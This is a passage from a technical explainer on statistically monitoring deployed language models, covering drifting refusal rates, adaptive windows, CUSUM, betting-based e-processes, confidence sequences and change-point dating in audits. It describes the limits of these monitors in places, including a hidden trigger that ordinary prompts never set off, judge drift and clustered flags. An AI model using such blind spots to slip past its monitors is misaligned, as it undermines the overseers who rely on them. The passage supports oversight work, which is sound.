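| 7 days | 0.06 | 0.053 | 0.080 |
| 14 days | 0.13 | 0.037 | 0.135 |
| 28 days | 0.27 | 0.026 | 0.271 |

Under this trend, a 28-day average over 280,000 conversations has nearly twice the error of an estimate from a single day's 10,000. The formula also implies that an operator who labels more conversations a day should shorten the window, because the extra labels reduce noise but not lag.

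If the trend is straight, fitting a line to the last 28 days and taking its end point estimates the current rate better than any trailing average, with an error of about 0.05 points. The operator is then assuming a steady slope instead of a steady rate, and the line will overshoot when the rise ends.

### How the traffic of deployed models moves

The right window depends on how quickly real traffic changes, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on this. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. In the year to July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use, technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Most of the shift away from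 work happened because existing users changed what they asked for, so an analyst could not correct for it by following a fixed group of users.

The share of work messages in OpenAI's data continued to decline steadily through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) reported that the first quarter of 2026 followed past trends.

Suppose a chatbot always refuses 3% of personal requests and 1% of the rest. A shift in traffic like ChatGPT's in that year would raise the chatbot's overall refusal rate from 2.06% to 2.46%, or about 0.001 percentage points a day. At that speed, the best trailing window is 32 days. A monthly average therefore works well for ordinary drift in traffic, but it is much too slow for a rate that climbs by 0.02 points a day. Chatterji and colleagues use a 28-day lagging window in their charts of topics, which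 is reasonable for a trend that lasts a year.

An operator can't assume that another service's trend will hold on its own service. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% over the study period in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to share. The categories and dates differ from those in the ChatGPT study, but use of the two services may well have been changing in opposite directions.

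Traffic also has regular cycles. Anthropic (2026) studied conversations with its chatbot Claude and with Cowork, its product for longer tasks, in the June edition of its Economic Index. Personal use made up about 35% of these conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. For a chatbot with the 3% and 1% refusal rates above, the weekly cycle alone would move the overall rate from about 1.7% on Friday to 2.0% on Saturday, a change of twice the sampling error.

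A process whose statistics repeat on a fixed schedule is called cyclostationary. *Second-order Processes I* (Wang, 2025) treats such processes as a representative kind of non-stationary process. For a weekly cycle, an analyst can compare each Saturday with other Saturdays, or average over whole weeks. A five-day trailing window contains no weekend days on a Friday and two on a Sunday, so its average rises and falls every week. A seven-day window removes this problem and performs only slightly worse in the table above.

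Yearly cycles are harder to identify than weekly ones. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and on 16 April they dropped sharply. A log that begins in January can't show whether such a surge happens every year. Anthropic's earlier reports used seven-day samples, which average out the weekly cycle but are easily skewed by a date like this. Anthropic now samples conversations every day.

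Other changes are sudden. When ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities in spring 2025, multimedia requests spiked in April and then stayed well above their old level. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the range of topics each participant raised grew steadily, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A new model can thus change both what people ask for and how the model answers, so a plain comparison of refusal rates before and after the release will mix the two effects.

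Analysts often treat a log with such jumps as piecewise stationary, meaning stable between change points, and estimate a separate rate for each stretch. An operator knows some of the change points in advance from release dates. The assumption can also suit sudden changes outside AI. Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, forecast electricity demand in early 2020 with a method that tracks how long the current regime has lasted. After the Covid lockdown on 7 March, the tracked duration rose steadily, as it should in a new stable period.

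### Adaptive windows

When nobody knows how fast the rate is changing, the data can help to set the window. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed an algorithm called ADWIN that keeps a long window while the records look stable and shortens it when they don't. For labels of 1 and 0 it works as follows:

1. Add the newest label to the window.
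2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at each possible point in turn, and compare the refusal rates in the two parts.
3. If the rates at any split differ by more than a threshold, drop records from the old end and test again.
4. When no split exceeds the threshold, use the average of the remaining window as the current estimate.

With n₀ older records and n₁ newer ones, n records in all, and v for the variance of the labels, a practical threshold is

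√(2vL/m) + 2L/(3m), where m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁) and L = ln(2n/δ)

The operator chooses δ, which limits the chance of dropping records at any one step when the rate is constant. The threshold is high when either part of the split is small, so a few odd records will rarely shorten the window. Testing every split would be slow on a large log, so a more efficient version, ADWIN2, summarises older records in blocks and tests only the splits between blocks.

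Suppose the refusal rate has stood at 2% for 20 days and then jumps to 3%, with δ set at 1%. Leaving out chance variation, ADWIN drops old records after just under 10,000 new ones, or about a day. (Alarms for sudden change use related tests.)

ADWIN does much worse with a slow climb. At 0.02 points a day, the window grows to about a month before any split exceeds the threshold, and the estimate then lags by about 0.3 points. That is slightly worse than the fixed 28-day average and far worse than the five-day one. ADWIN reacts slowly to small differences because it guards against false cuts, so an operator who expects gradual change should cap the window's length.

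ADWIN will also shorten the window if a change in the traffic alone moves the overall rate far enough.

### Holding the traffic mix fixed

Weighting each request type's refusal rate by that type's share of traffic in a reference period, as in the coding and medical example, removes the effect of changes in the traffic mix. The reweighted rate stays flat as long as the refusal rate within each type does, so the overall traffic need not be stationary.

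If the raw refusal rate rises while the fixed-mix rate stays flat, users are meeting more refusals, but the model has probably not become more restrictive. Chatterji and colleagues used weights for a third purpose, to correct for a source that had sampled conversations at a rate that varied over time. They adjusted the weights to match total message volumes. Their reweighted figures still include real changes in what people asked for.

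An estimate that holds the mix of requests fixed becomes less precise as actual traffic moves away from that mix. When technical help falls from 12% to 5% of traffic, a sample of 10,000 conversations contains 500 such requests instead of 1,200, and the sampling error of the refusal rate for that type rises by 55%. The operator can correct this by labelling extra conversations of that type. Extra labelling does not help with requests that were impossible in the reference period, because they have no share in the fixed mix.

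Task types can also shift between products. The Decoder reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, while coding was moving to Anthropic's programming interface. An operator that monitors only the chat product would miss many coding tasks, and those it still records may not be typical.

Conversations that produce the same type of output, such as code or a blog post, can differ greatly. Anthropic's June report rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork. The different mix of outputs explained about a third of this gap, and the rest came from people delegating more within the same type of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article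 took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. An analyst who reweighted by output type alone would remove only about a third of the gap, and might attribute the rest to the model instead of to how people used it.

### Carrying an audit forward

In a retrospective audit, the analyst can use the log itself to test whether the model's behaviour was stable. With 90 days of records and one judge, the analyst can compare the refusal rate in the first 45 days with that in the last 45, within each type of request and with weekdays matched. For the overall rate, the difference has a typical error of about 0.03 points. A steady trend of 0.0018 points a day would produce a significant difference about four times in five.

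Passing this test does not establish that the rate will stay the same. A trend of that size, which the test would miss one time in five, would add another 0.17 points over the following 90 days if it continued. An update, a new system prompt or a change in the users could move the rate by much more, and the old log gives no upper bound on the change. If an audit of January to March is published in June, readers must therefore assume stationarity again to apply its result to the model then in use. Naveed and colleagues describe comparison baselines as part of the starting point for monitoring, and an operator who judges new behaviour against an old baseline makes the same assumption.

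Checking the assumption requires new records. A random sample of 5,000 conversations from June has a typical error of 0.20 percentage points when the true rate is 2%. That sample would almost certainly reveal a jump to 3%, but would probably miss a rise of 0.17 points. Reducing the error to 0.05 points would take about 78,000 conversations.

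## How does a live monitor decide that behaviour has changed?

An operator who checks new records against an old baseline once, on a sample of known size, can use an ordinary significance test. At the 5% level, such a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A live monitor repeats the check every day or after every record, so its chance of raising at least one false alarm is much higher than 5%.

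### Repeated looks

Medical researchers know this problem well, because they often look at a trial's results while patients are still joining. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*, calculated how the chance of a "significant" result grows when someone tests the accumulated data again and again. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the classic figures for a 5% test of two equally good treatments:

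| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

If the test is repeated indefinitely, the chance of a false alarm reaches 100%. The difference between the treatments, relative to its expected sampling error, keeps fluctuating as data arrive and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. The chance grows even faster if each test uses only new data. For example, an operator who tests each day's refusals separately has a 99% chance of a false alarm within 100 days.

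These figures assume measurements that follow a bell curve. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a lower figure, 23% after 100 looks, for yes/no results tested after every pair of observations. The figure is lower partly because the first few results can't reach significance. A monitor that adds thousands of labels between looks is closer to the bell-curve case.

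Pocock's remedy is to use the same stricter test at every look at the accumulating data. Ten looks at the 1.06% level, or 20 at the 0.75% level, give an overall false alarm rate of 5%. But the researcher has to decide the number of looks in advance, and a live monitor runs indefinitely.

Monitoring of language models still suffers from the same mistake. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested what the paper calls the industry default, which repeats a 5% test on a rolling window at every new observation. Li ran it on 60 streams of scores in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of them, and on 67% in a second dataset.

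### CUSUM

A monitor can be designed around how often it raises false alarms instead of a 5% error rate. The best-known method of this kind is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

Suppose a behaviour normally appears in 1% of conversations, and the operator wants to know quickly if it rises to 2%. Write p₀ for the normal rate and p₁ for the feared one. Each judged conversation gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable its label is at p₁ than at p₀:

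flagged: log(p₁/p₀) = log 2 = +0.693

not flagged: log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = log(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102

CUSUM adds up these scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

C(n) = max(0, C(n−1) + score of record n)

The monitor raises an alarm when C(n) reaches a threshold h. At the normal rate the scores are negative on average, so the total stays near zero most of the time. After the change they average

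D = p₁ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = 0.0039

and the total climbs. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell the new rate from the old one. The floor at zero matters because a long quiet period would otherwise leave the total far below zero, and a real change would have to make up all that ground before anyone noticed it.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and slower detection, but the two don't move at the same speed. The average run length, the mean number of records before a false alarm when nothing has changed, grows roughly in proportion to e^h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to h. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that there is a limit to how good this bargain can get. If the average run length must be at least γ, the best possible delay is of order

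log(γ) / D

when γ is large, as *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) states the result. CUSUM reaches this limit, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work. Lorden's delay is a worst case, over both the time of the change and the records that came before it. For CUSUM the worst case is a total that stands at zero when the change arrives.

With one false alarm per million records, log(γ) is 13.8, and dividing by 0.0039 gives about 3,500 judged records. In 3,500 conversations, a 2% rate produces about 70 flags, compared with 35 at the old 1% rate. If the judge labels 10,000 conversations a day, detection takes a little over eight hours, and false alarms come about once in 100 days. At 500 labels a day, detection takes a week.

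The formula is a first approximation. A threshold of 13.8 guarantees an average run length of at least a million records, but for these two rates the actual average is about 400 million. An operator who trusts the assumed rates can lower the threshold to 7.8, which gives about one false alarm per million records and reduces the average delay to about 1,800 records.

Raising the threshold to make false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 590 records to the detection delay. Small changes, however, take far more records to detect than large ones. By Lorden's formula, a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 330 records to detect, while a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 280,000.

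### What an average run length leaves open

A CUSUM detector with an average run length of 100 days has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first ten days and a 63% chance in the first 100, because its false alarms arrive at nearly random times. Other detectors can be worse. One that raised an alarm at the first record half the time, and otherwise waited two million records, would have an average run length of about a million records. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) describes this problem of early false alarms and adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time.

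A stricter option is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often slows detection. The stricter limit suits a regulator who certifies one version of a model and would investigate any alarm. An operator who watches a service for years will usually accept an occasional false alarm in return for faster detection.

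### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Methods that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm are anytime-valid, and the easiest way to understand them is as a game. A bettor suspects that the flagged rate is no longer 1%. She starts with $1, and before each conversation she bets about 1% of her money that the judge will flag it, at odds of 99 to 1. If the judge does, her money doubles. If not, she keeps 98.99% of it. At a true rate of 1%, her money is multiplied on average by

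0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899 = 1

so the game is fair, and she can't expect to gain by playing longer or by choosing when to stop. After 1,000 conversations with ten flags she has about 4 cents. With 20 flags she has $50.

Her wealth is the evidence against the old rate. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how likely she is to build up that wealth by luck. If she starts a fair game with $1 and never goes into debt, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, she could plan to stop at $20 and would leave with more than $1 on average, so the game would not be fair. A monitor that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often anyone checks it.

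Statisticians call the wealth from such a fair game a test martingale. An e-process is a more general version, in which the average wealth at any stopping time can't exceed the opening $1. The bettor's game is an e-process for every rate up to 1%, because a rate below 1% makes her lose money on average. If the true rate is 2% from the start, she reaches $20 after about 800 conversations.

A single game is slow to detect a late change. After 100,000 ordinary conversations the bettor's typical wealth is about 10⁻¹³⁵ dollars, and if the rate then doubles, she needs about 80,000 more conversations to get back to $1. Lorden's solution was to start a new test at every record, as if a new bettor with $1 joined before each conversation, and to raise the alarm as soon as any test does. CUSUM tracks the richest of these bettors. Its total is the logarithm of her wealth, with a floor at zero, so the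 threshold of 13.8 corresponds to $1 million.

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the wealth of all the bettors instead, which makes its guarantee easy to prove. Because every game is fair, the total wealth on average equals the money paid in, which is $1 per record. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches $1 million, the average run length is therefore at least a million records. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this construction and also limits the delay. The total includes the wealth of the bettor who joins just after the change, so the alarm goes off no later than when her wealth alone reaches $1 million.

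### Confidence sequences

The same game can estimate the rate as well as raise an alarm. Each possible rate has its own bettor, who bets against it, and a rate drops out for good once its bettor reaches $20. The rates left after each conversation form an interval, and the series of these intervals is called a confidence sequence. By Ville's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate.

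Confidence sequences give wider intervals than ordinary confidence intervals. If the judge flags 200 of 10,000 conversations, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 1.73% to 2.27%. A common kind of confidence sequence, tuned to be tightest at that point, runs from about 1.58% to 2.42%. The ordinary interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only if the operator decided in advance to compute it after 10,000 conversations. With a confidence sequence, the operator can publish an interval every morning and act on whichever one looks alarming without losing the 95% coverage.

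### When nobody knows what the new behaviour will be

The worked example assumed that the rate would go to exactly 2%. A real operator doesn't know the new rate in advance, and a detector built for the wrong change can do badly. For the CUSUM above, the scores average more than zero only if the new rate exceeds 1.44%. If the rate settles at 1.2%, the total still tends to fall, and the monitor raises an alarm only by chance. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) attributes this loss of efficiency to fixing a target in advance.

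The usual answer is to spread the bets across several possible new rates. Here, each new bettor splits $1 equally between five accounts, for rates of 1.2%, 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The combined game is still fair, so the false alarm guarantee doesn't change. The account closest to the true rate starts with 20 cents instead of $1, so it has to grow by an extra factor of five, which takes log(5)/D more records. The table gives approximate delays from a starting rate of 1%, with the false alarm guarantee set at one per million records.

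| True new rate | Detector built for 2% | Detector built for the true rate | Bets spread over five rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | only by luck | 73,000 | 81,000 |
| 1.5% | 35,000 | 12,600 | 14,100 |
| 2% | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,900 |
| 3% | 1,260 | 1,050 | 1,170 |
| 5% | 550 | 330 | 370 |

Spreading the bets makes the delay about 12% longer than it would be if the new rate were known, a small increase in exchange for protection against guessing wrong. This also seems to answer the objection, at least for a single rate. A monitor that should catch falls as well as rises also needs betting accounts for lower rates.

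The spread can also be continuous. For bell-curve data with variance v, where S is the sum of the first n observations and the normal average is zero, a bettor can spread her stake over all possible new averages according to a bell curve of width τ. Her wealth is then

√( v / (v + nτ²) ) × exp( τ²S² / (2v(v + nτ²)) )

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a comparison of two groups of pupils that did not differ. With 100 looks at the data, an ordinary 5% test gave a false positive in 37.6% of 20,000 runs, very close to the classic figure. The betting test gave a false positive in about 2% of runs, whether τ was 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

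A bettor can also use all earlier records to choose her next bet. The betting stays fair as long as she fixes each bet before seeing the record it concerns.

### Tests on deployed models

Researchers have tried these methods on machine-learning models since about 2021. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) wanted an alarm only for harmful changes. They first used labelled data from before deployment to estimate an upper bound on the model's error rate. They then tracked the error rate after deployment with a confidence sequence, and raised an alarm when its lower bound exceeded the earlier upper bound plus a tolerance.

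In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received either clean or distorted images in batches of 50. The experiment tolerated a rise in errors of up to ten points, and the researchers repeated each setting 50 times. Only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, though to a human eye it is arguably the mildest distortion. In a test on photographs with three strengths of artificial fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. For an AI operator, the useful idea is the tolerance, because real traffic always varies a little and a test of whether the refusal rate is exactly 2% will eventually raise an alarm over a difference too small to matter.

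The method needs true labels, but they may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a related test for deployed models.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to language models directly. Their test gives the same prompts to a baseline model and to the current one, and a classifier scores both sets of answers. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the next ones will differ. If φ is the network's output, b the baseline's score and b′ the current model's, each prompt multiplies the wealth by

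(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where ε is a tolerance. With ε at zero, the game is fair if the two models' scores follow the same distribution.

The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and tested each version against its original for changes in toxic language. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. In a separate translation experiment, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator in nearly every run after 100 samples.

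Because both models answer the same prompts, a change in traffic can't cause the alarm. But the operator has to keep the old model running, and the result covers only the prompts in the test. Richter and colleagues say the method isn't designed for isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor based on betting on ranks. The monitor measures how badly the model predicted each new outcome and ranks that error among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A bettor who splits her money between "unusually large" errors, "unusually small" errors and no bet can profit from many kinds of change without knowing what the new behaviour looks like.

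They compared this with Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach on three prediction tasks, each time changing the relation between inputs and outcomes. The table shows how many records each method needed to detect the change, averaged over 200 runs.

| Task | Ranks, at most 1% chance of any false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | Ranks, average run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same run length |
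|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Rank betting was three to five times as fast under the strict limit. Most of that advantage disappeared with an average run length of 20,000, and on bike rentals there was almost no difference in speed.

A plain rank test also raises alarms over harmless changes. In one experiment, it raised an alarm when the mix of people in the medical data shifted in a way that made the model's prediction ranges more reliable. WATCH avoids this by giving more weight to old records that resemble the new inputs, much as an operator might hold the mix of requests fixed. It also runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, not a change in who is using the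 model.

Li's study is the most relevant to current practice because it monitors a language-model judge as well as the product. The main monitor uses a betting test to detect a fall in the judge's scores for the product. A second monitor uses a betting test to detect a change in the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings on 200 items that people have already rated. The current judge re-scores one of these items for every five new items. A worse product can't affect the 200 items, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

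Each stream had 1,200 items, any change came after the 300th, and Li ran each condition 60 times. When a newer and more lenient model replaced the judge, the betting monitor detected the change in 97% of runs, with a median delay of 498 items. It raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. Page-Hinkley, which is closely related to CUSUM and which Li calibrated on 60 unchanged streams, detected the new judge in only 8% of runs and had a false alarm rate of 8%. On a second dataset, of summaries, the betting monitor detected the change in 83% of runs and Page-Hinkley in 40%.

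Li's system also has to determine whether the product or the judge changed. A stricter scoring prompt lowers the product's scores, so both monitors may raise an alarm. The system attributes the change to the judge if the judge's alarm comes first or within 300 items after the product's. With the stricter prompt, this rule was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 120 on the summaries. The rule depends on checking the judge often enough. One test artificially shifted the judge's scores and used only 50 rated items, one re-scoring per 20 new items and a shorter wait. The system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

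Li also compared one monitor for all traffic with separate monitors for each topic and quality measure. When quality fell mildly on only one topic, the pooled monitor did not detect the decline at any of the three labelling budgets, while the separate monitors did. Running 30 monitors requires each to pass a threshold 30 times as high, but this lengthens the detection delay only modestly because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold.

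All four studies built their streams from research datasets, so the change came at a known point and the records arrived in a convenient order. Their results show that the methods work when their assumptions hold, and that the common alternative fails even then, but don't establish how well the methods would work on a live product's log.

### Conversations and feedback

Many methods, including plain rank betting, require the records to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same records is equally probable. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains why this assumption is doubtful for deployed language models. Each message in a conversation depends on the ones before it, users adapt to the answers they get, and tools return results that affect the next step.

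A guarantee about false alarms can fail when flagged messages cluster. Suppose that 1% of messages still show the behaviour, but in runs of five, because a model that has started doing something in a conversation tends to carry on. If the monitor treats each message as a separate record, a CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 raises a false alarm about every 26,000 messages instead of every 400 million. In the betting game, odds of 99 to 1 are fair only if the chance of a flag is 1% given everything so far. Right after the first flag in a run, the chance is far higher, so the bettor makes money even though the overall rate hasn't changed.

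Xie proposes one score for each completed conversation, which removes this problem, but some dependence between scores will remain. A user who meets a refusal may open a new conversation and try again, so one refusal can lead to several. Xie therefore suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each score given the history before it. The bettor would then need odds that account for recent events, so the operator would need a good model of how records normally depend on one another.

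Dependence between records has also led to an error in the theory of rank betting. Early versions of *WATCH* contained a theorem that was false as stated, which Prinster and colleagues corrected by requiring that each record depend only on which values came before it, not on their order. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, because the hypothesis they tested treats the records as independent, which satisfies the condition. A conversation would normally violate it, because what comes next depends on whether a refusal came before or after a rephrased request.

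When an operator responds to an alarm by rolling back the model or rewriting its system prompt, later records depend on the monitor's earlier output. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines an extreme case, models that keep adapting while in use under the control of their own monitor, where this feedback breaks exchangeability. It also points out that the average run length concerns only the first false alarm and does not limit how many follow after the monitor restarts.

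Xie notes that after a real change, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions. That includes measuring a new normal rate, and a small error in this baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. When the rate is 1%, a baseline estimated from 10,000 judged conversations is typically off by 0.1 percentage points. If the operator sets the baseline at 1% and the true rate is 1.1%, a CUSUM tuned for one false alarm per million records will give one about every 250,000 records.

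## How does an audit date a change and find its cause?

A monitor's alarm indicates that behaviour has probably changed, but not when or why. According to *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026), the main aims of offline work are to test whether anything changed, estimate the date of the change, and state how uncertain that date is.

### Splitting the log into stretches

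An auditor can look for the dates that best divide the log into stretches, each with its own constant rate. To compare divisions, the auditor gives each stretch a cost that measures how badly a constant rate fits it. For a stretch of n judged conversations with k flags, a common choice is

cost = −2 × ( k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n) )

which is minus twice the log-likelihood at the best-fitting rate. An extra change point never raises the total cost, so the cost alone would favour far too many stretches. The auditor therefore adds a penalty λ for each change point and picks the division with the lowest

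sum of the costs + λ × number of change points

One standard penalty, the Schwarz criterion, adds log N for each extra quantity the auditor has to estimate, where N is the number of records in the whole log. Each change point adds two such quantities, a date and a new rate, so λ is 2 log N.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 conversations on Monday and 200 of 10,000 on Tuesday. Splitting the data at midnight improves the fit by 34.5, well above the penalty of 19.8, so the auditor keeps the split. If 110 of Tuesday's flags came in the first 5,000 conversations and 90 in the rest, splitting there too would improve the fit by only about 2, so the auditor would not split Tuesday.

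Finding the best division is hard because a 90-day log can be split at any of 89 midnights, which gives about 6 × 10²⁶ possible divisions. Binary segmentation, a popular shortcut, finds the best single split, then the best split within each part, and stops when no split improves the fit by more than its penalty. It is fast but can miss a short-lived fault. Suppose there are 10,000 labels a day and the refusal rate is 2%, except for three days in the middle of the log when it is 3%. The best single split improves the fit by less than 5, which is below the penalty of 27, so binary segmentation stops without finding anything. Splitting at both ends of the three days would improve the fit by about 128, against a total penalty of 55.

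Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, gave a faster way to find the division with the lowest total. Their method, PELT (pruned exact linear time), works through the log from the start:

1. For each point s, consider every earlier point t as the possible last change before s. The total is the best score up to t, plus the cost of the stretch from t to s, plus λ.
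2. Store the lowest of these totals as the best score up to s, along with the t that produced it.
3. Discard for good any t whose best score, plus the cost of the stretch from t to s, is at least the best score up to s.
4. At the end of the log, trace the stored points backwards to read off the change points.

Step 3 is safe because a division whose last change is at t can never later do better than one whose last change is at s. The method is therefore exact, unlike binary segmentation.

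PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) runs in linear time only under certain conditions, mainly that change points keep appearing as the log grows. In a long log with a single change, it can discard few candidate change points, and in the worst case the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of records. For 900,000 separate labels, that could mean about 400 billion comparisons. Hourly counts over the same 90 days need at most 2.3 million, but they date a change only to the hour.

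### How precisely can an audit date a change?

Suppose an auditor knows that a flagged rate rose from 1% to 2% at some point and wants the date. If the proposed date is m records too late, the auditor is treating m records from the 2% period as if they came from the 1% period. Each of them lowers the log-likelihood by D on average, where D is the same divergence of 0.0039 that set the speed of the live monitor. The evidence against the wrong date becomes noticeable once m × D reaches about 1, which happens at

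m = 1/D ≈ 250 records

The figure is about 320 for a date that is too early. The live monitor needed about 3,500 records to detect the same change, because it had to limit false alarms to one per million records. An auditor who already knows that a change happened doesn't need the extra records that this limit requires.

These are typical errors, and large ones are fairly common. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lectures for economists, gives an approximate distribution for the error. Its scale is the variance of one record divided by the square of the jump. For a rise from 1% to 2%, about half of estimates fall within 220 records of the true date, and 95% fall within about 1,600. With 10,000 labels a day, 1,600 records is just under four hours. *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) proves that no method can improve on that scale by more than a constant factor.

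An auditor can date the change more precisely by labelling more of the stored log. Once the first pass has narrowed the change to one day, the auditor could label 100,000 conversations from that day, and an error of 250 records would then span less than four minutes.

Small changes are much harder to date. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues, 2020) shows that once a change is large enough to detect, the dating error depends only on the size of the jump, not on where in the log it happened. If a refusal rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1% halfway through 90 days, the audit would probably detect the change, but Hansen's formula gives a 95% interval of about three weeks on either side of the estimated date.

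Hansen reports that the usual confidence intervals for a break's date tend to be too narrow when the break is small or moderate, so they miss the true date too often. For a possible break in the growth of US output, the usual 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, while a more cautious method gave 1981 to 2011, almost the end of the data. The curve whose minimum marks the best date had no sharp minimum, which Hansen thinks suggests a weak break or none.

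A live alarm makes the change harder to date, because the records stop when the evidence reaches a threshold. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) constructs a set of candidate dates that accounts for this. The set contains the true date with a chosen probability, provided the alarm was not false.

### Choosing the question after seeing the data

The calculation above assumed that a change had happened, but often the auditor has only a chart with a suspicious step in it. An ordinary significance test comparing the rates before and after the step gives too many false alarms when the auditor chose that date because the two sides looked different. If nothing changed and the auditor tests the date in the middle 70% of the log where the change looks strongest, a 5% test finds a "significant" change about 40% of the time.

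An ordinary test is fine if the date of the change comes from a release record, but a date found by a search needs a higher threshold. For a single rate, Hansen gives 12.16 as the 1% threshold for the largest test statistic over all dates, compared with 6.63 for one date fixed in advance. Even the higher thresholds can be too low in small samples. Hansen's test for a change in a forecasting model of US output gave a p-value of 0.008, but a simulation fitted to the data raised it to 0.106.

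*Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten, 2019) corrects for the search directly. Its test calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear by chance among data sets in which the same search would have found the same change point. Earlier tests of this kind also required those data sets to match on details such as the order in which the search found the change points, which made real changes harder to confirm. In one simulated series, dropping these extra requirements confirmed five more real changes and no additional false ones. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) extends the approach to changes in how much a measurement fluctuates.

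A simpler remedy is to find the date in one part of the data and test it in another. *TUNE* (2024) objects that searching only part of the sample makes the search less accurate. That is a serious drawback when data are scarce, but an AI operator usually has far more stored conversations than labels, so the auditor can search all the existing labels and then have the judge label a fresh sample from each side of the date. The fresh sample should come from different users, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. This test can't rule out a temporary oddity in the traffic around that date, which would affect both the original conversations and the fresh ones.

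Searching over many behaviours can produce false findings, just as searching over many dates can. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Trying different products, languages and user groups raises the chance further. The fresh sample guards against this too, as long as the auditor writes down the behaviour, group and date before looking at the sample.

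### From a date to a cause

Suppose an audit dates a rise in refusals to 10 March, the day of an update. The update may well have made the model more likely to refuse, but a new release can also change what people ask for. Hansen warns of a similar problem in regression, where a test for a change in the relationship between inputs and output can give a positive result when only the inputs have changed.

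The most direct comparison is between requests that the update affected and requests from the same hours that it didn't. If the operator sends a random 10% of traffic to the new version, users' changing interests affect both groups equally, and any difference in refusal rate must come from the new version or from chance. Without random assignment, the groups may differ in other ways. For example, early adopters may ask harder questions.

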